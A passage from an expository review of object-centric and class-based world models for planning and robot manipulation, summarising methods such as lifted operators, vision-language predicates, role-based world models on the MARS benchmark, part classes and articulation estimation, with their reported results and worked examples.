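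In a grid world where a mouse looks for food and avoids monsters and traps, Yu and colleagues trained OOCDM with certain numbers of food items, monsters and traps, then tested it with other numbers without further training. Planning with OOCDM earned an average of 88.8 points on the unseen combinations, compared with 70.8 for a version in which every attribute could influence every other, though scores varied enough between runs that the two overlapped. The gap between models with and without classes was much wider when the numbers of objects were fixed but the starting positions were unfamiliar. OOCDM earned 75.1 points, and no model without classes earned more than 2.

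### Learning the classes from effects

A designer chose the classes in all of these examples. An agent could instead group objects by how they respond to its actions. *Autonomous Learning of Object-Centric Abstractions for High-Level Planning* (James, Rosman and Konidaris, 2022) describes an agent that tries ready-made skills, such as picking up a block, at random. From the results it learns operators, each with a precondition, which specifies when a skill works, and an effect, which specifies what the skill changes. Anything not listed in the effect stays the same.

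At first, each operator refers to particular objects. Take two identical doors, a block and one skill that opens doors. The agent learns one operator that opens door 1 and another that opens door 2, and then lists what each operator does to each object:

| Object | Operator 1 | Operator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | opens it | nothing |
| Door 2 | nothing | opens it |
| Block | nothing | nothing |

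The order of the entries doesn't matter, so the doors have the same effects and the agent merges them into one class. It can then replace "door 1 is open" and "door 2 is open" with a single predicate, open(x), where x is any door. A predicate is a true-or-false statement with gaps for objects. Operators with such gaps are called lifted operators, and each gap can be filled only by objects of its class. In a building with a hundred doors, one lifted operator for opening doors replaces a hundred separate operators.

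This procedure applies the idea of bisimulation to objects instead of whole states, but less strictly. James and colleagues define two objects as fully equivalent if they have the same preconditions and effects under every skill, but in practice they compare only effects. Two cupboards that both open would therefore fall into one class even if the robot has to unlatch one first.

In Blocks World, a classic planning problem in which a hand stacks blocks, the agent put all three blocks into one class and the hand into another. This reduced 30 operators to 6. A second test had 23 objects, including wood, iron, gold and workshops, which the agent could collect and combine into tools. It formed six classes that did not follow the designer's labels. One class held objects the agent could pick up and use for crafting, and another held objects it could pick up but not use. The agent formed this last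 class by mistake, because it had never seen anyone craft with those objects in its 20 practice episodes.

The hardest test was set in five rooms of the video game Minecraft, where the agent had to fetch a pickaxe, break blocks, craft a clock and open a chest. The shortest plan used 28 skills. The agent received a separate image of each object, so it had to learn what the images meant but not how to find the objects. James and colleagues then gave it five tasks in random order, with the objects and doors in different places, and repeated this 80 times. The agent kept every operator from earlier tasks and explored each new task until its model predicted that the best plan would work. It had to learn fewer operators from scratch with each task. The number of skill executions also fell, towards the minimum needed to learn each new layout.

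Layouts do not transfer, because the agent describes each situation relative to the objects. Two closed doors look the same from the front but lead to different rooms. For each task, the agent has to relearn which locations matter and which object is at each one. *Learning Abstract and Transferable Representations for Planning* (James, Rosman and Konidaris, 2022) gives the example of breaking a gold block. The precondition is that the agent is at a certain location, facing an unbroken gold block. Only the location changes from task to task.

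### Predicates from a vision-language model

*From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar et al., 2025) obtains predicates from a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images. Its method, pix2pred, starts from a few human demonstrations, each a sequence of images with the names of the skills used between them. The user supplies the skills, the object types and a few predicates that describe goals. The method then has four steps.

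1. Propose. The vision-language model looks at each demonstration and suggests statements about particular objects, such as OnTop(apple, coffee table). A program replaces the objects with their types, which gives OnTop(movable object, table).
2. Label. The vision-language model judges whether each statement is true in each image.
3. Select. A search program adds one predicate at a time. For each candidate it learns lifted operators from the demonstrations and scores how efficiently a planner could use them. It keeps the best candidate and stops when the score barely improves.
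4. Plan. In a new scene, the vision-language model labels the selected predicates, and a conventional planner searches for a sequence of skills that reaches the goal.

Selecting a subset of the predicates is essential. The vision-language model usually generated more than 100 candidates, and a version that used them all solved no tasks in simulation because its operators overfitted the demonstrations.

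Athalye and colleagues also tested pix2pred on a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. It learned to clear and wipe tables from six demonstrations and to operate a juicer from ten. The comparison method, ViLa, shows the demonstrations to a vision-language model and directly asks it for a plan. The table gives the number of correct plans in three trials.

| Task and method | New objects | New surroundings | More objects | New goal 1 | New goal 2 |
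|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning, pix2pred | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cleaning, ViLa | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Juicing, pix2pred | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Juicing, ViLa | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The main advantage is that a planner can chain operators in an order nobody has shown it, to reach goals that combine steps from different demonstrations. The results on new objects are encouraging but narrow, because the objects had to belong to types from the demonstrations and a person had to write an unambiguous description of each one, such as "small round coffee table". All of pix2pred's failures in the real-world tests occurred because the vision-language model evaluated a predicate incorrectly. That model was Gemini 2.0 Flash, so a current one would probably make fewer such mistakes.

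### Rules written as programs

*VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) writes class-level knowledge as computer code. Each predicate is a short Python program that can query a vision-language model. The program for "the robot is holding this block" first checks the gripper and returns false if the gripper is open. Otherwise, it crops the image to the block and the gripper and queries the model. Other predicates build on existing ones. For example, a block is on a plate if it rests directly on the plate or on another block that is on the plate. The method learns from the robot's own attempts, including failed ones, instead of from demonstrations. In five simulated environments, it solved nearly all test tasks, which had more objects than the practice tasks.

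*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang et al., 2025), tested on Atari games, predicts movement from frame to frame instead of the results of whole skills. A language model looks at short stretches of play and writes hundreds of small programs, each of which sets a single attribute of a single object type under some condition. For instance, one program checks all players against all conveyor belts and sets a player's horizontal velocity to −1 if the player touches a belt while the user presses nothing. The rule is written for a pair of classes, so it also applies to belts in rooms the agent has never visited.

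The programs often disagree, so PoE-World multiplies their predictions. The probability of an attribute value o is

p(o) ∝ Π pᵢ(o)^θᵢ, multiplied over all programs i,

where θᵢ is a weight that training fits to the recorded play. Suppose a velocity can be −2, 0 or 2. One program predicts −2 because the user pressed "left", and another predicts 0 because the player touches a ladder. Each gives its own value a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1. With weights of 2 and 1, the products are 0.8² × 0.1 = 0.064 for −2, 0.1² × 0.8 = 0.008 for 0 and 0.001 for 2, so −2 gets a probability of 88%. A program whose condition doesn't hold gives all values the same probability and has no influence. Training deletes programs with weights below 0.01.

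Piriyakulkij and colleagues gave PoE-World fewer than 1,000 frames of play from each of two games, then let it play up to 3,000 steps. They built a version of Pong with three balls and three opponents, and a rearranged version of *Montezuma's Revenge* with more enemies and ladders. WorldCoder writes one program for the whole game. PPO learns a policy by trial and error without a world model. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, and in *Montezuma's Revenge* an agent scores only if it reaches a key.

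| Agent | Pong | Pong, changed | Montezuma | Montezuma, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World with a planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder with the same planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World lost little when the number of balls changed, whereas the well-trained PPO agent lost most of its lead. PoE-World still played Pong badly, however, and its perfect scores in *Montezuma's Revenge* don't reflect some failures. The planner reached the key in five of nine attempts on the original game and four of nine on the changed version. The object types came from a detector that the researchers had to repair by hand for each game. The changed versions contain only known types, so they test new arrangements and numbers of objects.

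### Predicting whether a change will succeed

*Efficient Exploration and Discriminative World Model Learning with an Object-Centric Abstraction* (GX-Chen, Marino and Fergus, 2025) trains a model to predict only whether a particular change to a particular object will succeed, whereas the rules so far predict what an action will do. The state is a set of items, each with an identity, such as "potion", and an attribute, such as "in inventory". An action b specifies an item and the attribute it should have next. The network estimates q(X, b), the probability that the change succeeds in state X. The model predicts that, with probability q, the next state is X with that one attribute changed, and otherwise X stays the same.

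They call this a discriminative world model, in contrast to a generative one, which has to spread probability over all possible next states. With the same small set of recorded transitions, the discriminative model planned better. To plan, the agent gives each possible change a length of −log q and finds the shortest path, which is also the most likely to succeed. It prefers two steps with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98, whose combined length is 0.03, to a single step with a probability of 0.9, whose length is 0.11.

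The agent was tested in MiniHack, a set of small tasks based on the dungeon game NetHack. It practised for 200,000 frames with items that freeze things, such as a wand or a horn, and then had to use boots or a potion that make it levitate. It performed reasonably well with these unfamiliar items immediately, and improved further during another 50,000 frames of training. Dreamer-v3, a leading generative world model, learned more slowly after the same kind of practice than when it trained from scratch. It benefited from practice only when it received rewards for using the items.

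GX-Chen and colleagues examined the network to see why the knowledge transferred. It grouped unfamiliar items by attribute, so "boots, underfoot" had a similar internal vector to "wand, underfoot", and what the network learned from picking up the wand also applied to the boots. Shared attributes define a class here, though nobody labeled which items belong together.

The transfer failed on a longer task that required both kinds of item. A levitating agent cannot pick things up, so it has to collect everything before it levitates and then cast the freezing spell. Practice with freezing items did not lead to good results without further training, probably because the agent could not learn that restriction from it. Even after further training, the practised model earned less reward than one trained on the task from scratch.

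Most of the experiments also gave the agent its items and attributes. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained a network to extract them from observations, the network needed 100,000 labelled transitions. Attributes have to be discrete, so the model can represent "in inventory" but not how full a mug is.

### When members of a class differ

Class-level rules assume that any two members with the same attributes behave alike. Suppose a corridor has ten identical-looking doors, two of them locked, and the robot fails to open an unlocked door one time in ten because its grip slips. A rule fitted to the whole class predicts that opening a door succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. This is wrong for every door, since the true probability is 0.9 for eight of them and 0 for the other two. The rule still predicts 0.72 after a failed attempt, so the robot may keep trying the same locked door.

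The agent has to give each door a hidden attribute, "locked", and update its estimate after each attempt. A rule that allows for several random outcomes does not help, because it treats a permanent difference between doors as chance. Suppose 20% of doors are locked and an attempt to open an unlocked door fails 10% of the time. After one failure, the probability that the door is locked is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 71%, and the chance that another attempt succeeds falls to 26%. After two failures, that chance is below 4%, and the agent should try another door.

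Yu and colleagues discuss this problem for the strategy game StarCraft. If a designer puts marines (human soldiers) and zerglings (small alien attackers) into a single class, "unit", its members no longer have interchangeable effects on other objects. The designer can split the class in two or add attributes that account for the difference, such as faction and attack range. In principle, extra attributes can always make the members interchangeable again, since even each object's number in the list can serve as an attribute. Where the designer doesn't know what the difference is, Yu and colleagues let the network learn a hidden code for each object. But a number in a list gives no information about an object that the agent has never handled, and a code that stands in for the number is unlikely to give much more.

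In James and colleagues' experiments, the agent uses objects' identities when their classes are not enough. If only one key fits a certain door, the agent's operator has to refer to that specific key and door. This makes the plan correct, but the agent must find the matching pair again in every new task.

If the difference is visible, an agent can learn to split the class by itself. One of Liang and colleagues' environments contains white marble blocks too heavy for the robot to lift. VisualPredicator shows a vision-language model scenes in which a skill worked and scenes in which it failed, and prompts it to propose a predicate that separates them. The method learned to tell which goals were impossible, but a version limited to measured features, such as positions, did not, because those features don't distinguish heavy blocks from light ones. VisualPredicator's solution depends on marble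 looking different from other materials, so if one mug in a set had lead hidden in its base, the robot would find out only by lifting it.

Splitting a class also has disadvantages. Dividing one of the kitchen's four classes raises the number of pairwise rules from 16 to 25 and leaves fewer examples for learning about each half. Much of what the agent knew about the old class would still be true of both halves. A heavy mug and a light one hold coffee equally well, but the agent would have to learn this separately for two unrelated classes. Diuk and colleagues proposed that classes should inherit rules from a common superclass, but left the method for future work.

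## Levels of kind and functional roles

In a taxonomy, narrow classes inherit rules from wider ones, so heavy and light mugs can share whatever the agent knows about mugs in general. When the agent has no rules for an object, it can use those of the nearest wider class it knows. For example, a teacup is a cup, a cup is a drinking vessel, and a drinking vessel is a container, so an agent with no rules for teacups or cups can use its rules for drinking vessels.

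### A stack of state abstractions

*Leveraging class abstraction for commonsense reinforcement learning via residual policy gradient methods* (Höpner, Tiddi and van Hoof, 2022) turns a taxonomy into a series of state abstractions. Its states are sets of objects, such as {teacup, apple}. The taxonomy is a tree with the objects as leaves and the class "entity" as the root. The first abstraction replaces each object with its class, which gives {cup, fruit}. The second gives {drinking vessel, food}, and so on. In a tree of depth L, step i replaces everything at depth L + 1 − i with its parent and keeps the rest unchanged.

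Suppose a kitchen has twelve objects in four classes of three, and the four classes form two superclasses. If one of these objects is on the table or the shelf, there are 24 possible states when we record the object and its location, eight when we replace the object with its class, and four when we replace the class with its superclass.

None of these steps is guaranteed to be a bisimulation. Höpner and colleagues accept that their abstractions may be wrong and leave the agent to correct them.

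### Choosing a level

A wide class covers more new objects than a narrow one but predicts less about each. Suppose a robot has handled 24 containers: eight cups, eight glasses, and a mix of eight boxes, baskets and tubs.

| Level | Objects handled | Held small items | Held water | Had a handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Drinking vessel | 16 | 16 | 16 | 7 |
| Container | 24 | 24 | 18 | 10 |

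The robot gives a new cup a 7/8 (88%) chance of having a handle. If it knows only that the object is a drinking vessel, the chance drops to 44%. A bucket is not a drinking vessel, so the robot has to use the container level. It can still predict that the bucket will hold small items, but it gives only a 75% chance that it will hold water.

People face the same trade-off and usually settle on the basic level. *Of Pandemics and Zombies*, a paper on how existing concepts influenced behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic, gives the example of a brown blob in someone's back yard. If it is a groundhog, the person can go out and look, but if it is a bear cub, they should stay indoors. "Animal" would be correct in both cases but would not help them decide.

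The best level also depends on how much the agent has seen. If the robot has handled only one cup, and that cup leaked, it should not conclude that all cups leak. A simple statistical remedy is to estimate the probability as

(k + mq) / (n + m),

where k is the number of successes among n objects in the narrow class, q is the estimate from the wider class and m sets how much weight q gets. With q = 0.95 and m = 4, one leaking cup lowers the probability that the next cup holds water to 76%. Ten leaking cups lower it to 27%, so evidence about the narrow class gradually overrides what the robot inherited.

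### Correcting general knowledge with specific knowledge

Höpner and colleagues trained neural networks to make this kind of correction. They took their tree from WordNet, a hand-built English database that connects nouns with "is a kind of" links. A program followed the links from each object up to "entity" and merged the resulting chains.

Each level of the tree has its own network, which scores every action. The agent adds up the scores from all levels and turns the totals into probabilities. Suppose the "vessel" network scores "put it in the cupboard" at 2 and "put it in the fridge" at 0, which gives the cupboard a probability of 88%. For a milk jug, the object-level network can add 4 to the fridge's score, raising its probability to 88%. An unfamiliar vessel should go in the cupboard, as long as the object-level network adds little for objects it was not trained on.

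Ordinary training does not ensure this. The network for individual objects could learn the right place for every object in the training set, leaving the general networks with nothing to learn, and the agent would then be unable to handle a new object. Höpner and colleagues therefore used a residual update. Let πᵢ be the policy that adds up the scores from level i and all the more general levels. Training adjusts the network at level i only to improve πᵢ. The most general network is trained to perform as well as possible alone, and each lower network learns to correct the errors of the levels above it.

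The main test was Textworld Commonsense, a text game in which an agent puts household objects where they usually belong. The table shows the average share of the available reward over ten training runs, and the number of steps the agent took out of a maximum of 50.

| Method | Reward, familiar objects | Reward, unseen objects | Steps, unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classes | 0.91 | 0.85 | 29.4 |
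| WordNet classes, scores simply added | 0.88 | 0.87 | 26.2 |
| WordNet classes, residual update | 0.93 | 0.94 | 24.0 |
| Hand-made classes, residual update | 0.96 | 0.96 | 20.0 |

With the residual update, the agent did as well with unseen objects as with familiar ones. A tree of classes from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, made learning worse because the program had matched many objects to the wrong entries and so grouped unrelated things.

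The results were less favourable in Wordcraft, a game in which the agent combines ingredients to make a goal object. With random vectors for the objects, classes helped the agent make goals it had not trained on. With GloVe vectors, which encode how words occur together in text, the agent did better than with classes, and adding classes gave no benefit. Höpner and colleagues explain that recipes in Wordcraft rarely follow class rules. One exception is the aeroplane, which is made from a bird and something like a machine. The agent learned to pick the right ingredients for it by recognizing a vertebrate and a machine. When the agent trained on 10% of the goals instead of 80%, GloVe vectors alone did worst. A taxonomy seems to help most when the agent has little other evidence.

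The method learns a policy and does not predict next states, so it is only indirect evidence of what a taxonomy could do for a world model. It also dates from a time when WordNet was a natural source of common-sense knowledge. A current language model can name the class of almost any household object, but that class may not be the useful one.

### One object in several taxonomies

Every class in the WordNet tree has one parent, but people can group the same object in several ways. *How Infants and Young Children Learn About Food*, a systematic review, describes an experiment by Nguyen in which two-year-olds chose which of two pictures was "the same kind of thing" as a third. They picked items of the same taxonomic kind more often than chance, and also items that belonged to the same script, meaning a familiar routine such as breakfast. Adults also use different features in different domains,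 sorting foods mainly by colour, texture and smell, and other objects mainly by shape. Eight- and nine-month-old infants showed no sign of this difference, so children probably have to learn it.

For a robot, the useful grouping of objects can change with each instruction. *Semantic Role-Structured World Model for Physical Interaction Planning* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes SemRole, a world model with separate vectors for the gripper, the target (the object to move) and the goal (where it should end up). The instruction determines which object is the target. Two more vectors describe the current phase of the task and the relations between the gripper, target and goal. The phase matters because opening the gripper is a mistake while the robot is carrying the object but correct once the object rests on the goal.

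On LIBERO, the set of simulated household tasks, a version with five ordinary slots succeeded in 55% of trials. Giving the slots the instruction raised this to 62%. Adding separate target and goal vectors raised it another six points to 68%, and adding relations raised it to 73%. The full model, with gripper and phase, reached 83%. Training needs labels for roles, relations and phases, which are expensive outside simulation. The model also assumes one main target and one main goal, and Cheng and colleagues say that using tools may require more roles.

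### Affordances and partial models

SemRole's roles describe an object's place in a task. Another kind of functional class describes what an agent can do with an object, which the psychologist James Gibson called the object's affordances. Swimming is an affordance of water for a fish but not for a land animal. A seat is anything one can sit on above the ground, whatever its shape or colour.

Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, defined affordances for Markov decision processes. Each action a has an intent Iₐ(s), which is the distribution over next states that the action should produce in state s. The pair (s, a) is an affordance if

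½ Σ |Iₐ(s′ | s) − p(s′ | s, a)| ≤ ε, summed over all next states s′.

Suppose the intent of "grasp" is to have the mug in the gripper. If the gripper is beside the mug and grasping works 95% of the time, the left-hand side is 0.05. If the gripper is across the room, grasping never works and the left-hand side is 1. With ε = 0.1, only the first situation affords grasping. The agent can then learn a partial model, which predicts the effects of actions only in situations that afford them. It has less to learn, and it searches through fewer actions when it plans. Khetarpal and colleagues proved that a limited set of affordances is better when data is limited, and that the set can grow as more data comes in.

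Considering only relevant actions can greatly reduce the search needed for planning. Suppose an agent has 20 possible actions, five of which are worth considering at each step, and only one sequence of six actions reaches the goal. Random search needs 20⁶ = 64 million attempts on average with all the actions, but 5⁶ = 15,625 with the five. If the five leave out a necessary action, the search never succeeds. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, prevent this by giving the remaining actions a small probability. They prove that adapting this probability takes at most about 2e(L + 1.5) times as many attempts as using the best fixed probability for each task, where L is the length of the sequence.

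They also prove that a sufficiently competent agent must already have a partial model. If an agent's policy reliably completes tasks of up to n steps, its choices can be used to recover transition probabilities for its affordances. The typical error is about ½ √((1 + ζ) / (n(1 − ζ))), where ζ is how far the agent's chance of success may fall below the best possible. For n = 100 and ζ = 0.1, this is about 0.055.

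The experiments used a large language model to predict what happens when a simulated robot arm moves blocks on a table. The full model considered all actions, while the partial model first listed the possible ones and predicted only their results. With three blocks and a limit of four simulated searches per decision, the full model never reached the goal. The partial model reached it in five steps on average, or two when given the correct list of possible actions. With seven blocks, the partial model received an average reward of 0.21, compared with −0.84 for the full model. Each figure comes from only four runs.

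When Khetarpal and colleagues gave the planner a perfect simulator but wrong affordances, it failed badly. They wrote the intents by hand, as prompts stating, for example, that a block is movable only when nothing is on top of it. Affordances can also help without a world model. *BridgeACT* (2026), a method for turning human demonstrations into robot actions, generalised better than competing methods to unseen objects and scenes in tests where a real robot picked up, opened and cut things.

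### A world where stone yields diamonds

Knowing what familiar objects usually do can be a handicap when they behave differently. *Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this problem, based on Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game in which an agent gathers materials, makes tools and tries to unlock 22 achievements. *Mars* keeps Crafter's objects and achievements but changes the terrain, the creatures and food, or what materials yield and require. For example, cows may attack. The table shows some of the changes in the world where only materials and tools differ.

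| Object | Ordinary game | Changed world |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | wood, by hand | stone, with an iron pickaxe |
| Stone | stone, with a wooden pickaxe | diamond, by hand |
| Grass | sometimes a sapling, by hand | wood, by hand |
| Table | costs two wood | costs two diamonds |

An agent earns 1 point for each achievement, and gains or loses 0.1 for each point of health it gains or loses. GPT-4, prompted to reason before each action, averaged 7.7 in the ordinary game and 5.0 in this changed world. When Tang and colleagues also gave it the rules of the ordinary game, its score in the changed world fell to 1.8. In another test, a version that wrote down rules mined a diamond and received coal, but recorded that mining diamonds yields diamonds. Skilled human players scored between 16 and 18 after five practice episodes.

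The world model Dreamer-v3 had a similar problem. After a million steps of training in the ordinary game, it scored 11.5 there but averaged only 3.6 across the seven changed worlds. When trained for a million steps in each changed world, it averaged 7.9.

### RoleWorld

If "stone" no longer predicts what stone does, an agent can still keep the idea of something one harvests. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoleWorld*, base a world model on this idea. It has three components:

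- A role prototype describes a function without naming an object. A SourceProvider, for example, is something from which the agent can harvest a resource.
- Parameters describe how a particular object fills the role in a particular world, such as which tool harvesting requires and what it yields.
- Transition rules refer to prototypes and their parameters, never to object names. Each rule specifies an event, the roles of the participants, a condition and the effects.

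A harvesting rule might state that if the agent interacts with a SourceProvider while holding the required tool, the yield goes into the agent's inventory. The rule works in both columns of the table above, and only the parameters for trees, stone and grass differ. One object can have several compatible roles, and a prototype can include state variables for properties that change during play.

A large language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acts as the teacher and builds the prototypes and rules from at most five episodes of the ordinary game. It checks each proposed rule against recorded actions and can set up controlled trials to settle doubtful cases. It merges two prototypes if their events, participants and effects have the same structure, and turns the remaining differences into parameters.

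In the changed worlds, the agent plays without the teacher, and the prototypes and rules stay fixed. A second language model chooses the actions. A program that the teacher wrote shows this model what each action requires, what the rules predict and how uncertain the predictions are. The agent starts with the roles and parameters from the ordinary game and corrects them as follows.

1. Before each update, the agent has several hypotheses about an object, each consisting of a role and parameter values, with a probability for each. It runs the rules under each combination of hypotheses and compares the predictions with what happened.
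2. If the outcome was of the right type but had the wrong value, the agent changes the parameters. For example, if it expected wood from a tree and got coal, the tree is still a SourceProvider, and only its yield is wrong.
3. If no parameters can explain the outcome, the agent adds, removes or replaces roles, choosing from the existing prototypes.
4. It accepts a revision only if the new hypothesis explains everything that has happened in the episode better than the old one did.

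The probability of each combination of hypotheses H changes according to

Pₜ(H) ∝ Pₜ₋₁(H) · Lₜ(H),

where Lₜ(H) is the probability that H gave to the outcome. Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that grass yields a sapling one time in ten, and a 20% chance that it yields one every second time. If the first attempt produces a sapling, the products are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the second hypothesis now has a probability of 56%.

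An agent that revises parameters first keeps most of what it has transferred. If it stopped treating the tree as a source of anything, it would have to rediscover that the tree can be harvested.

### Scores on MARS

Xiao and colleagues compared RoleWorld with five other methods. ReAct reasons before each action. Induction from Reflection writes rules in plain language, and WALL-E learns executable rules that correct a language model's predictions. PoE-World and WorldCoder write the world model as programs. The table gives the average reward over the seven changed worlds, with nine runs in each world, for two language models that choose the actions.

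| Method | Practice before the test | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | none | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Induction from Reflection | 5 episodes in each changed world | 2.1 | 6.8 |
| PoE-World | 5 episodes in each changed world | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| WALL-E | 5 episodes in each changed world | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| WorldCoder | up to 5 episodes in the ordinary game | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| RoleWorld | up to 5 episodes in the ordinary game | 6.5 | 8.1 |

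WorldCoder is the fairest comparison because it had the same practice as RoleWorld and could also revise its model during the test. RoleWorld's lead over Induction from Reflection shrinks from 4.4 points to 1.3 with the stronger language model, but Induction from Reflection had practised in each world and RoleWorld had not. RoleWorld with GPT-5.6 Luna also scored slightly higher than Dreamer-v3 after a million steps in each world. In the hardest world, which changes terrain, survival and materials together, it scored only 3.3 points.

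In further tests with Qwen3-8B, a version that kept the original roles and parameters throughout averaged 4.9, compared with 1.0 for the language model alone, so much of the benefit came from knowledge that was still true. When only the terrain changed, this version scored 9.7 against 9.4 for the full method, but when materials and tools changed, it scored 0.9 against 6.8. A version that could revise parameters but not roles scored 1.4 when materials and tools changed. Its low score suggests that changing roles was essential, but may also reflect that it could not update its record of which functions it had verified.

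The agent's decisions were a bigger weakness than its model of the world. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the language model with a hand-written planner that used the same roles and updates, the average score rose from 6.5 to 12.2. Removing the instructions that encourage the agent to test uncertain roles lowered the average to 3.6, below the score of the version that learned nothing new.

Xiao and colleagues also corrupted the agent's initial knowledge of the ordinary game, which consists of 30 role assignments and 110 parameters. With 90% of the roles wrong, the agent recovered all the correct roles within 100 deliberate tests, and 95% of the parameters were right after 300 tests. With 90% of the parameters wrong but the roles intact, only 65% of the parameters were right after 300 tests. A wrong role tends to produce an obviously different outcome, while a wrong parameter may be noticeable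 only when the agent has a certain tool or amount of material.

### Functions outside the library

RoleWorld cannot create new roles after it leaves the source world. If stone in a new world exploded a few seconds after the agent touched it, and no prototype covered delayed explosions, the agent could try other parameters and roles but could not describe the explosion. Xiao and colleagues restrict their method to changes that the existing library can express. MARS suits this restriction because its designers alter the functions of existing objects and add no new ones.

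The library also depends on knowledge from outside the five episodes of play. Xiao and colleagues supplied the rule language, the event types and the program that executes the rules, and the teacher is a language model that may already know the game. In 2024, GPT-4 correctly answered 81% of the questions in a multiple-choice quiz on Crafter's rules. Finding suitable roles in an unfamiliar domain, from physical interactions instead of text, would be a harder test.

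The agent's ability to correct wrong roles is encouraging for unfamiliar objects, since starting with random roles is not much better than starting with none. But that agent could test each object repeatedly with little harm, whereas a robot that drops a wine glass to learn whether it is breakable may break it. RoleWorld also receives the names of objects as text and never sees their shapes, so it cannot guess from a spout that a watering can pours.

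## Handling new objects through familiar parts

A robot that has never seen a bread maker may still be able to operate one, because it has learned how hinged lids, round knobs and push buttons work. The partonomy lists the bread maker's parts, and the taxonomy gives each part's kind. The robot then needs one transition rule for each kind of part, however many kinds of object share it. Slot models, which did poorly when a pushed block changed shape, have no rules for kinds of parts. Message passing over a part tree carries information between the parts of one object, but reusing it on another object also requires assigning each part a kind.

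### Part classes defined by shape and motion

Geng, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *GAPartNet*, argued that classes of parts are more basic than categories of objects, because handles differ less in shape and use than pieces of furniture do. They call their classes "generalizable and actionable parts". Members of a class must have similar shapes, so that a vision system can recognize them, and a robot must be able to move them in the same way. There are nine classes:

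- straight fixed handles, round fixed handles and hinged handles
- hinged lids and sliding lids
- hinged doors, sliding drawers, hinged knobs and sliding buttons

Part classes are distinguished by motion, as with a lid that swings open and one that moves in a straight line, or by shape, as with a straight fixed handle and a round one. Tversky and Hemenway's working assumption was that similar parts have similar functions. With these classes the assumption is true by definition, because a part that looks like a door but slides does not count as a hinged door. The robot still has to work out the class from what it can see.

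Each class also has a standard coordinate frame, which fixes, for example, the direction of a door's hinge axis. Given a part's class and pose, a simple hand-written rule can determine where the robot should grasp and which way it should pull.

Geng and colleagues labelled 8,489 parts on 1,166 objects in 27 categories. Each class of part occurs in 8.8 object categories on average, so an agent can learn about hinged doors from safes and apply what it learns to microwaves. But 65% of the parts are buttons, more than half of the buttons are on keyboards, and only 78 parts are hinged handles.

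The main test was whether a network could find parts on object categories absent from its training. The network received a partial point cloud, a set of points in space measured by a depth camera, and had to mark and classify each part. One difficulty is that a part's surroundings change with the category. Round handles sit on top of lids in the coffee machines used for training, but on the fronts of drawers in the tables used for testing. Geng and colleagues therefore trained a second network to guess the object's category from the first network's features, and trained the first to make that guess fail. This encourages features that describe the part rather than the object it belongs to.

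The network's average precision was 76.5% on familiar categories and 37.2% on unseen ones, where a mask counts as correct if its overlap with the true part (IoU) is at least 0.5. Average precision falls when the network misses parts or marks false ones. A rule for pulling handles transfers to a new appliance only if the robot finds the handle, and this network found parts much less reliably on unseen categories. *PartManip* (2023) uses the same part classes to test whether policies trained on some object categories work on others, without giving the policies the correct part masks.

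### Estimating a joint from one photograph

To act on a part, the robot needs a kinematic model, which describes an object as rigid pieces, called links, connected by joints. Each joint has a type, an axis and limits. A microwave door has a revolute joint, which rotates around a vertical line through the hinge up to a maximum angle. A drawer has a prismatic joint, which slides along a direction up to a maximum distance. From this information, the robot can calculate where the handle will be at every stage of opening.

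Suppose a microwave door is 40 cm wide, with its handle at the outer edge. When the door opens by an angle θ, the handle moves 40 sin θ cm towards the robot and 40 (1 − cos θ) cm sideways. At 10 degrees, that is 6.9 cm outwards and 0.6 cm sideways. At 30 degrees, it is 20 cm outwards and 5.4 cm sideways. A robot that mistakes the door for a drawer therefore pulls in almost the right direction at first, but its error grows as the door opens.

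*Query-Conditioned Articulation Estimation from a Single Image* (Werby, Scaparro and Arras, 2026) describes QueryArt, a model that estimates the joint before the robot touches anything. It receives a colour image, the camera's calibration and one selected point, usually on the handle. It predicts whether the point is fixed, rotates or slides, and the direction of the axis. For a rotating part, it also predicts the offset from the selected point to the axis.

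A single photograph cannot show this offset in centimetres, because a door twice as wide at twice the distance would look the same. QueryArt therefore predicts the offset as a multiple of the selected point's depth. If the prediction is 0.5 and a depth camera measures 80 cm to the handle, the hinge is 40 cm from the handle.

Werby and colleagues tested QueryArt on two collections of real recordings kept out of training. A prediction counted as correct if it had the right joint type, an axis within 10 degrees of the true one, and an average error of at most 10 cm in the predicted motion. QueryArt was correct in 69% of cases on one collection and 80% on the other, compared with 59% and 53% for the best earlier method. A Boston Dynamics Spot robot then used QueryArt's predictions to open drawers, cabinets and doors that were not in the training data, and succeeded in 40 of 57 trials (70%). This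 rate overstates how often the robot would open new furniture unaided, because a person chose each grasping point and Werby and colleagues left out trials in which the grasp failed. All 17 counted failures came from wrong predictions, and the robot did not revise a prediction once it had started to pull.

### Correcting the estimate while pulling

An object's appearance does not always show how its parts move. *Online Estimation and Manipulation of Articulated Objects* (Buchanan, Röfer et al., 2026) uses a cabinet whose four doors look identical when closed but open in different ways, so they cannot be assigned to the right part classes by appearance. As with the identical-looking doors, some of which were locked, the robot has to start with a guess and update it from what happens when it tries to open them.

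Their method describes every joint as a screw motion, with a vector v for sliding and a vector ω for rotation. A point at position c on the moving part then moves in the direction

v + ω × c,

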